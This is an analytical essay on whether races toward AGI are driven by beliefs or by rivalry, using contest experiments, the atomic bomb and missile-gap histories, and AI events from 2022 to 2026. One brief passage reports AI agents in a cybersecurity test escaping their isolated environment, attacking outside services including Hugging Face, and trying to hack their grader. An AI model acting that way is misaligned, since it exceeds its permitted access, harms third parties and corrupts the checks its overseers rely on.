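This result is less certain than it looks, because the experimenters looked for patterns only after their predictions had failed. When they used the kind of analysis they had originally planned, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the coefficient was only 0.28 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Earlier choices by both players also influenced later ones, so the figures do not show that one Unsafe choice caused the next.

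The finding in the title, that falling behind makes people less safe, is weaker still. It appeared after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, where each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and lost significance when the analysis left out how participants had played in the first round (p = 0.11). After rounds in which a participant had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, a lead slightly increased the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe.

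The experiment also can't show how much risk a rival adds, because every participant had one. Guaranteeing the prize to some participants, while keeping the risks and round payments the same, would have allowed that comparison. The payoffs suggest that participants with a guaranteed prize should almost always have chosen Safe when the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. But people who chose Unsafe more than half the time at a 90% maximum may have misjudged the risk or enjoyed taking it, and they might have chosen Unsafe quite often even without a rival.

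### Contests with more rivals, or with none

Other economics experiments did vary the number of rivals. In *Competition and Incentives* (Schmidt, Fey and Thoma, 2017), 130 people in Munich played managers who chose how much costly effort to put into a project that might cut their firm's costs. Some had no competitor, some had one and some had three. The experimenters set the bonuses so that 40 points was the most profitable effort in all three cases, as long as any competitors also chose 40.

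Lone managers put in an average of 50.4 points of effort, compared with 63.5 for those with one competitor and 59.5 for those with three. The managers with competitors worked harder even though they had less to gain from extra effort. When one manager put in more, the others earned less by trying harder, so the most profitable response to competitors putting in about 60 points was, if anything, less than 40.

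Schmidt and colleagues then ran a second experiment to find out why. Some managers saw how much effort a competitor had already made, while others faced the same odds but were told that these came from market conditions. The managers with a human competitor made more effort on average, but not significantly more. The clearer difference was that they tried harder when the competitor had tried harder, whereas lone managers tried less when market conditions got worse. People seem to treat a strong rival as a challenge, but not bad odds.

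However, a company can work harder without cutting any safety tests, so more effort does not necessarily mean more risk. Also, in most contest experiments, each person makes less effort as the number of players grows, because each has a smaller chance of winning. Schmidt and colleagues adjusted the bonuses to remove that effect.

In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) measured risk-taking directly in a contest among students in Norway. In each of 15 rounds, players received 100 points and could bet some of them in a lottery, with a 20% chance of getting back four times their bet and an 80% chance of losing it. The player with the most points at the end of the round won a cash prize, and ties were broken at random. Since most bets lost, a player who bet less than everyone else was the most likely to win. The best choice was therefore to bet nothing, whatever the others did and however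 much a player liked risk.

Students with one opponent bet 17.8 points on average, and those with three bet 36.7. When groups of four also learned the winner's final total, the average rose to about 50. Students bet more after someone else won with a high total, and tended to bet less after winning a round themselves. Both patterns resemble the AI race experiment's findings on unsafe opponents and falling behind, even though these students could not gain anything by taking the risk.

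Part of the effect may come from learning. In the first round, the gap between groups of two and groups of four was small enough to be due to chance. By the last round, 75% of the students with one opponent bet nothing, compared with 28% of those with three. Someone who bets nothing against three others usually loses anyway, which makes it harder to see that betting nothing is right. An AI company that loses ground while being careful might similarly conclude, wrongly, that being careful was a mistake, though it has far more time and expertise to think it through than the students had.

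The comparison doesn't fully isolate rivalry, because the larger groups also had a larger prize. To keep average earnings equal, Eriksen and Kvaløy gave the winner 100 kroner in groups of four and 50 in groups of two. The larger prize gave nobody a reason to bet, but it may have made the contest more exciting.

Professional athletes respond to competition too. In *Competition and Risk-Taking* (2022), Gürtler, Struth and Thon studied biathlon, which combines skiing and shooting. Their model predicts that people will more readily risk a large loss for an immediate gain when they have more competitors and when those competitors are close. Race data and a survey of biathletes supported this. Athletes know their sport far better than students know an unfamiliar lottery, so inexperience doesn't fully explain why competition affects risk-taking.

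None of these experiments shows what happens when the prize for being first is small. *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* (Spadoni and Potters, 2018) came closest. Players competed in groups of two or eight. In some contests the best performance always won, while in others a better performance only improved a player's chance of winning, as extra tickets do in a raffle. Players were especially likely to take more risks in groups of eight when the best performance always won. Fudenberg and Koh's model has the same kind of interaction, with a rival adding more risk when the market rewards a lead more.

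## Races that continued after their founding belief proved wrong

Unlike players in a contest experiment, who know that their rival is competing, governments have sometimes spent years racing an opponent who was hardly racing at all. In the 1940s the United States built an atomic bomb out of fear that Germany was building one. In the late 1950s it hurried to build long-range missiles out of fear that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds. Both American programmes continued after the country's leaders learned that Germany had no serious bomb programme and that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles in 1961.

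If beliefs create a race, correcting them should end it. The programmes in these cases may have continued because money, staff and careers sustained them whatever anyone believed, because leaders found a new purpose for them, or because the correction came too late or reached too few people to matter. Only the first explanation would mean that the race no longer needed a belief to sustain it, which would be evidence against the view that beliefs create races. Comparing when people learned the truth with when they made their decisions can help tell these explanations apart.

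### The German bomb

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the atomic laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans did. The warning also helped his case for speeding up his own work. American fears of a German bomb peaked that summer, as the United States moved from research to production.

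At about the same time, Germany decided against a crash programme. Its scientists knew that a bomb was possible but thought it would take more effort than Germany could spare and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They continued small-scale research on reactors.

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic bomb programme was making no real progress, partly because Germany did not seem to be building the industrial plants a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme, replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German bomb was unlikely but could not yet rule it out. In February Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that the United States was "probably in a race with the enemy", but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

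Firm evidence came in November 1944, when the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers that followed the Allied armies, captured German documents in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, its scientific leader, later wrote that this was eight months before the first American bomb test, in a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the spring of 1945. (The historian Rainer Karlsch has since argued that the Germans got further than Alsos found. Wellerstein rejects his main thesis but thinks his documents show that the mission missed some things.)

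Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, was the only scientist to leave because he learned that Germany was not working on a bomb. He had joined to deter Hitler from using one. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (1989), he recalled that the head of the British mission told him this in October 1944. His interviewer, the historian Martin Sherwin, was surprised because he thought nobody had real knowledge before Alsos. Wellerstein's account of British intelligence makes Rotblat's date plausible.

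### Why the Manhattan Project went on

Secrecy probably kept some scientists at work. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that the intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He said instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so colleagues who might have followed him never heard his argument. But everyone knew about Germany's surrender in May 1945, and the work did not slow down. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, testified in 1954 that its staff had never worked harder than in the months between the surrender and the use of the bomb.

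Momentum explains more of the scientists' behaviour. When Rotblat asked colleagues why they had stayed on the project, the most common answer was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

But the scientists did not control the budget, and the people who did saw other uses for a bomb. In June 1943 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, was already discussing with President Roosevelt how the programme's emphasis would shift if the target were Japan instead of Germany. Some of the scientists who stayed also hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan.

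The Soviet Union may have been another reason. Rotblat says that Groves remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. In the 1989 interview, Rotblat remembered Groves calling this one purpose of the project. Both versions are Rotblat's recollections from more than forty years later. If subduing the Soviets was already the real purpose, correcting the belief about Germany could hardly have changed Groves's mind.

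On balance, the evidence suggests that the government continued because it had a new purpose for the bomb, and that most scientists went along because of momentum. Wellerstein describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent against Germany to building a weapon for use against a country that had no bomb. By 1945 the United States was hurrying to end a war rather than to beat a rival to the bomb. Strictly speaking, the race with Germany ended when the belief behind it proved wrong, but the haste continued.

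### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies then had to guess how many missiles would follow. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history that reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, and later declassified documents show how the guesses for 1961 fell:

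| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
| --- | --- |
| 1958 | 500 missiles by 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |

By August 1958 the Soviets had tested only six ICBMs, far too few for a country about to deploy hundreds. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the missile maker Convair, took this to mean that the CIA was missing tests. The CIA gradually concluded instead that its forecast was wrong. Photographs from the new Corona satellites did most to settle the matter. By the summer of 1961 they had covered enough of the country to show that many suspected missile sites were not missile sites.

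Popular accounts often give a lower figure than the September estimate. The American Prospect (1994) reports that American intelligence found only four Soviet ICBMs, all at one test site, against 185 American ones. The declassified estimate, in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), gives 10 to 25 launchers, though it says the Soviets might be able to fire from only a few. The American figure is also uncertain. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, later put it at about forty operational missiles, but even then the United States was ahead of either Soviet count.

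The American build-up continued anyway. Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense on 20 January 1961 and said in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that it took him three or four weeks to learn that the gap was in America's favour. By then, President Kennedy had already sped up production of Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. He did so again on 28 March, according to *Promise and Power*, Shapley's (2013) biography of McNamara.

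The new intelligence estimate is dated 21 September. Two days later, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* proposed a force of land-based Minuteman missiles that would grow from 150 to 900 by 1967. The United States ended up with more. McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967) counted 1,000 Minuteman launchers and another 656 launchers on Polaris submarines. Shapley cites an earlier Pentagon study that found 200 Polaris missiles would be enough to deter a Soviet attack.

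### Why the build-up went on

By his own account, McNamara had known since February 1961 that the Soviets were behind, yet he was still recommending 1,000 Minuteman missiles in November 1962. A late correction therefore doesn't explain his recommendation, even though the estimate came only two days before the memo. He had already circulated a draft on 29 August, as LeMay (1961) mentions in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*.

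The correction may have reached too few people before 1961, but not afterward. According to Kaplan, senators heard only the Air Force's high estimates, and RAND's analysts stopped receiving the CIA's figures after 1958. President Eisenhower had reason to doubt the missile gap, because a supposed Soviet lead in bombers had proved false a few years earlier, but he could not explain his doubts to Congress without revealing secret spy flights. In February 1961, newspapers reported McNamara's remark that there was no gap, and in October his deputy announced American superiority in a speech.

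Momentum is a better explanation. The Air Force wanted 3,000 Minuteman missiles, and one of its generals told Kennedy he was expecting 10,000. Congress kept pressing McNamara to buy more. Kaplan argues that the Air Force had favoured high estimates of Soviet strength because they justified a larger budget. McNamara thought the Air Force had misread the data in good faith. An officer can sincerely believe an estimate that also helps his service, so they disagree partly about how much the budget influenced what people found convincing.

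McNamara explained the 1,000 missiles by what he believed the Soviets might build. Missiles ordered in 1962 would take five to seven years to arrive, so he had to guess how many the Soviets would have by then. He said he planned for the "most probable worst case". He remembered that Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, thought about 400 would be enough, and suspected that Kaysen had planned for the most likely case instead. If so, some 600 of the 1,000 missiles were meant to guard against a Soviet build-up that had not yet happened.

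The September estimate was consistent with this fear. It lowered the count for 1961 but predicted that the Soviets would have 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963 and could then add 100 or even 150 a year. At those rates, they would have had between 475 and 725 by mid-1967, so a planner who fully accepted the new estimate could still want hundreds of missiles.

Some officers also saw an opportunity in America's lead. McNamara recalled that in 1962 the Air Force wanted missiles for a first-strike force that could destroy so much of the Soviet arsenal that the Soviets could not retaliate effectively. Such a force would have given America a decisive advantage, but he told Kennedy that it was neither achievable nor desirable. *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 21* reports that McNamara did want more than a bare deterrent, so that America could hit important military targets if deterrence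 failed.

The record therefore again suggests that the race continued because a new belief replaced the old one, though momentum probably mattered more than it did with the bomb. McNamara's worst-case assumption explains why he ordered more than Kaysen wanted, but it cannot show that he would have ordered as many without pressure from Congress and the Air Force. In *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, Taylor told the president in 1961 that the military services thought the programme too small, while several of his own staff thought it too big.

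The correction may have limited the arms race even though it didn't stop it. If McNamara had believed that the Soviets were far ahead, he would have found it much harder to refuse the Air Force the 3,000 missiles it wanted.

The Soviet build-up did eventually come, and an estimate published by The Black Vault put the force at 1,527 ICBM launchers in October 1972. McNamara may have been right to plan for the worst, or his own build-up may have helped to cause it, as the spiral model would predict. He said that a Soviet leader facing twenty American warheads for every Soviet one would have been "scared to death". But according to the September 1961 estimate, Soviet leaders already wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable, so some of the build-up would probably have happened anyway.

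### Contests that did slow down

Germany's decision in 1942 is the best evidence from either case that beliefs matter. German and American scientists understood the possibility of a bomb at about the same time, and their countries were at war. The Americans thought a bomb was feasible in the short term and built one, while the Germans thought it was not and stayed with research, even though they had a real rival that was about to spend heavily. But Germany also had less to spend, so it is hard to separate a lack of belief from a lack of means, as it is with China and AGI.

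A contest can also slow when there is no longer a prize to win. After Americans landed on the Moon in July 1969, NASA cancelled three of its later landings, though its budget had been falling since the mid-1960s, so winning was not the only cause. The Soviet Union gave up its own landing programme in the 1970s without having sent a crew. The fifth-generation computer projects ended once their machines had failed commercially.

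The Moon race had a clear finish line, but the missile race had none, so a country that was ahead in 1961 could still fall behind by 1968. This may be why learning who was ahead did little to end the missile race. A race to AGI could resemble either race, depending on whether people expect the first AGI to settle the contest or the lead to keep changing hands.

### Limits of the comparison

Two American programmes are a small and unrepresentative sample. Historians have written so much about them partly because the United States kept building after its fears proved false. Programmes that governments quietly cancel when the threat disappears get much less attention, so cases like these tend to make races look more persistent than they are.

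Both corrections also concerned the rival. Nobody at Los Alamos learned in 1944 that an atomic bomb would be useless or was thirty years away, and McNamara never learned that missiles did not work. The cases are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if leaders stopped believing that AGI was near or would bring a decisive advantage. They are more relevant to what the United States might do if it became convinced that China was not racing.

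Finally, governments paid for both programmes and were their only customers. An AI company could keep racing after its beliefs had changed because slowing down might lose it sales and disappoint its shareholders, pressures the Manhattan Project did not face. But an AI company can also run out of money if investors stop believing, which was not a danger for Groves during the war.

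## How AI competition responded as beliefs shifted, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, executives and officials have changed their minds several times about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. This makes the recent record of AI a natural experiment, in which events changed beliefs that researchers could not have changed themselves. The experiment is rough because the events often changed several beliefs at once. The bomb and missile programmes offered no such test, because in both cases the Americans had been wrong only about their rival.

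| Date | Beliefs | Competition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2022 and 2023 | After ChatGPT, many people in Washington think AGI is imminent | Google answers with its own chatbot, and the leading companies ignore a call for a six-month pause |
| First half of 2025 | New American officials doubt that AGI is near | They still want to beat China |
| Second half of 2025 | A prominent forecaster moves AGI back about two years | Google raises its spending plans twice |
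| January 2026 | The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic expect AGI within years and would like to go slower | The four biggest spenders plan about $645 billion for 2026 |
| February 2026 | No clear change | Anthropic withdraws a promise to pause |
| July 2026 | AI agents attack Hugging Face, and 1,386 employees warn about automated AI research | Companies keep developing |
| August 2026 | OpenAI suspects that its next model is critically dangerous | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks |
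| September 2026 | Company heads say AI is advancing too fast | OpenAI releases the model, and the White House rejects a slowdown |
| October 2026 | No clear change | The four biggest spenders now plan about $730 billion |
| November 2026 | Anthropic repeats its warnings | Anthropic raises $107 billion and announces a six-week delay |

The two spending totals cover Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and use the middle of each range that Fitzgerald reported. (Microsoft's January figure was an estimate.)

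### Two early shifts

ChatGPT's success in late 2022 made many people expect AGI sooner, and competition picked up at once. Microsoft invested billions more in OpenAI in January 2023, and Google announced a rival chatbot two weeks later. This fits the view that shorter timelines cause racing, but ChatGPT also showed that millions of people wanted such a product, so Google would have had good reason to respond even if its leaders thought AGI was a century away.

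In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei did not sign it, and their companies did not pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that he still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models of 2023 could not deceive or cheat in any significant way and researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

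In the second half of 2025, some published timelines lengthened. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which superintelligence arrives soon, wrote in November that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario. His estimate was now "around 2030", about two years later than in the spring. Planned spending nevertheless rose. Google had expected to invest $85 billion in 2025, raised this to at least $91 billion in October, and then planned about twice as much for 2026. Amazon also planned a large increase.

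AI spending rose while some experts, including Kokotajlo, lengthened their timelines, but this does not show that executives' own timelines have no effect on spending. Kokotajlo does not set company budgets, and the executives who do had not obviously changed their minds. A delay from 2028 to 2030 would also matter little to a company whose new data centre will still be running in 2030.

### What Hassabis and Amodei said in Davos

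Hassabis and Amodei spoke at "The Day After AGI", a World Economic Forum session in Davos in January 2026. Amodei thought a model might do all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months, while Hassabis saw about an even chance of AGI by the end of the decade. Hassabis wanted "a slightly slower pace" than either of them expected, which he said would take some coordination, according to *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*. Amodei conceded that he would prefer Hassabis's timelines to be right.

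Hassabis went further when he told Emily Chang of Bloomberg that he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined. He added that he had always dreamed that the leading developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came close. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter.

Taken at face value, Hassabis's answer describes a trust dilemma, because in a prisoner's dilemma he would do better by racing while everyone else paused. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma also gains if the others stop, so he has a reason to say that he would stop too. His answer is therefore not enough to tell which game he thought he was in.

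In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic reasoned that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on. Its chief executive had wished for longer timelines a month earlier, so the change is hard to attribute to complacency about the technology.

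### The employees' statement

By the summer of 2026, AI was doing more of AI research. The Decoder reported that in June OpenAI's leaders expected AI systems, working with the company's researchers, to do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. The same report said they wanted an international body that could slow development. In November 2025, OpenAI had raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement.

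In July, without being asked to, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked five services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to hack the software that graded their work.

The same month, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also said that competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down first. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one.

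This is testimony from people inside the companies that rivalry stops them from acting on their fears. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. But the signatories also included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who help set the pace they were warning about. Unlike an ordinary engineer, a chief executive who blames competitive pressure may be excusing his own decisions as well as describing a constraint.

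John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed for a different reason. He thought the statement would help make it common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, meaning that everyone would know it and know that everyone else knew it. This matters in a trust dilemma, where someone who privately favours restraint keeps racing until he learns that others favour it too. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

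In July, Hassabis proposed an American-led watchdog that would be funded by the industry and answerable to the US government, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

### OpenAI pauses alone

OpenAI was the first company to slow down, and it did so without waiting for the others. On 7 August it determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the policy required a pause at that level. In February, Anthropic had dropped its own written promise to pause.

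OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that for two weeks the company halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. On 18 August the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, and it acknowledged delays to frontier research.

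Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. In mid-August the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). This was at about the time OpenAI was holding back its biggest training run. OpenAI then released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after raising the alarm about it.

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in announcing a pause. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had published a 186-page report arguing that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both companies were holding back some releases but neither was stopping.

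OpenAI paused on its own while it was behind Anthropic in revenue, which counts against the strongest claim about rivalry, that competition keeps any company from slowing down alone. But the pause was short, and Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. If he is right, competition for staff was one reason for the pause.

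### September 2026

On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Two days later Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that the danger was real. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). By 11 September Altman had told OpenAI's staff that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

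Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet.

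Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what the others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought an extra year or two spent on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

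Within 24 hours, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him (Martin, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). Altman said that focusing more on safety would have downsides but would be worth it (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026). He also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing. The same month, OpenAI called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

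Martin describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. But if such assurance would be enough for a company to slow down, that company is in a trust dilemma instead.

### Investors and governments respond

AI stocks fell in the days after the essay. Some sellers probably expected slower growth or new regulation, since investors who thought the calls were empty would have had little reason to sell. Martin sees the fall as an incentive for both companies not to slow down, since they were preparing to sell shares to the public. The effect does not seem to have lasted, as investors put $107 billion into Anthropic two months later even though Amodei had not withdrawn his warning.

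The White House had decided against a pause before the essay appeared. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". After the essay appeared, President Trump said he wanted to keep America's lead over China and "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. He blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI.

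These remarks suggest that the administration may want more from AI than governments have always wanted from industrial leadership. Its officials had doubted that AGI was near, yet Bessent and Trump talked about winning the AI race almost as if it would bring a decisive advantage. Someone can evidently believe strongly in such an advantage without having a particular timeline in mind.

China's government was no more receptive. It dismissed the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger to the United States and the world, which did not help his case for Chinese restraint. Even so, the White House took steps later that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei mentions in his next essay.

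On 29 September AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Neither agreement limits how fast anyone may develop AI, though auditors could make a later limit easier to verify.

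### Anthropic's steps in November

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) proposed federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed steps his company was already taking, two of which directly concern speed. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the first as an experiment in which Anthropic, after training a model that advances the frontier, will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable.

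The second is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the company's next model. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. No incident forced the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

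Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much later powerful AI would arrive as a result. His figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty:

| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait of 14 days after each model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

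The figures assume that developers keep to the waiting periods throughout the acceleration. In Lifland's model, the six-week pretraining delay delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A waiting period has more effect because it interrupts every round in which a new model helps to build its successor.

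Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks, because they are measuring different things. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay could halve its lead but would barely change when somebody builds a dangerous system. A company can therefore make a real commercial sacrifice that does little for safety, so it has good reason to want its rivals to slow down too.

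### Did anyone else slow down?

OpenAI had slowed down three months earlier. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear to have announced delays by early December. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also wrote that competition drives progress and helps prevent concentration of power. A company with this view may support common rules but is unlikely to want competition to end.

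In October, after the Hugging Face attack, the employees' statement and the September essay, the four biggest spenders planned to spend about 13% more in 2026 than they had planned in January. They justified most of the spending by customer demand, and companies can't quickly cancel half-built data centres. Amazon, the largest of the four, also never joined the calls to slow down. The totals therefore show that the competition for computing power continued, but they are poor evidence of how carefully Anthropic or OpenAI trained their models.

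Two companies appear to have slowed parts of their work for a matter of weeks. OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, but the slowdown was far shorter than the year or two that Amodei had said would make a great difference.

### Whose interests did the calls serve?

Many people doubted the calls were sincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and already did much of the testing it wanted the law to require of everyone. Karpf believes Amodei means what he says but points out that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Alex Bores, a New York legislator, observed that technology companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

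OpenAI's motives attracted suspicion too. Its quarterly revenue had grown from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion by June, but Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion, and some OpenAI shareholders were disappointed. In a Chinese report on the August pause, *"急踩刹车"，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, Liu (2026) repeats a worry that labs might start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders could not tell the difference. In September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position loses less than usual by postponing a large training run. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raised a similar doubt about Anthropic, suggesting that it might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers on to the next stage.

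Self-interest explains some companies' support for a coordinated slowdown better than others'. A slowdown would let the company in front keep its lead, which would suit Anthropic. It would suit OpenAI much less, yet Altman backed the idea too. Self-interest can also give a company reason to care about safety. Semafor argued that OpenAI had to fix its agents because it could not survive by selling unreliable products.

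The best way to judge the companies' sincerity is by what they gave up. Agreeing with an essay required no sacrifice, but OpenAI gave up some of its computing power to monitoring and accepted delays to its research, and Anthropic postponed a major training run while its competitors carried on. These sacrifices were real, though modest for companies of their size. Anthropic did not give up its listing, which would have been a far larger sacrifice.

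### Three readings of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the company heads who said that AI was accelerating asked for a slowdown, and two of their companies delayed some training. Shorter timelines therefore do not simply make people race, or company heads should have become keener to hurry.

A more careful version of the view that beliefs create the race could still be right. Amadori and colleagues found that people who expect superintelligence soon and think it may escape human control have long favoured restraint, so we would expect company heads to call for a slowdown if they moved towards that position. Beliefs about advantage also hardly changed. Amodei rejected a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage. Nobody with much influence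 stopped believing that leading in AI brings a major advantage, so the events of 2026 don't show what would happen if they did.

Observers also cannot use the record to separate the effect of timelines from the effect of fear of the technology, because the same events changed both. If shorter timelines raised race intensity by 10 points and greater fear lowered it by 8, an observer would see a rise of 2 points and might conclude that neither belief mattered much. Amodei's two reasons for slowing down have this problem, since one is mostly about speed and the other about danger.

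Trump and Amodei both knew how fast AI was improving, and both wanted to stay ahead of China. Amodei thought the danger was grave and wanted to slow down, while Trump dismissed the danger and did not want to. Comparing them at the same moment weakly suggests that beliefs about danger affect how much restraint people support, although a president and a chief executive differ in many other ways.

Those who think that rivalry creates the race can point to the reasons people gave for not slowing down more. Bessent named China, Anthropic had named other developers, and the employees named both companies and countries. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, explains the logic with invented figures. A company sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds superintelligence quickly, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome,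 so the company keeps going. A company with the same fears but no rivals could take as long as it liked.

This is the clearest way rivalry might have mattered in 2026 with beliefs held fixed. But the company in the example must also believe it is safer than its rivals. If every lab believes this about itself, all of them will race, even though most of them must be wrong.

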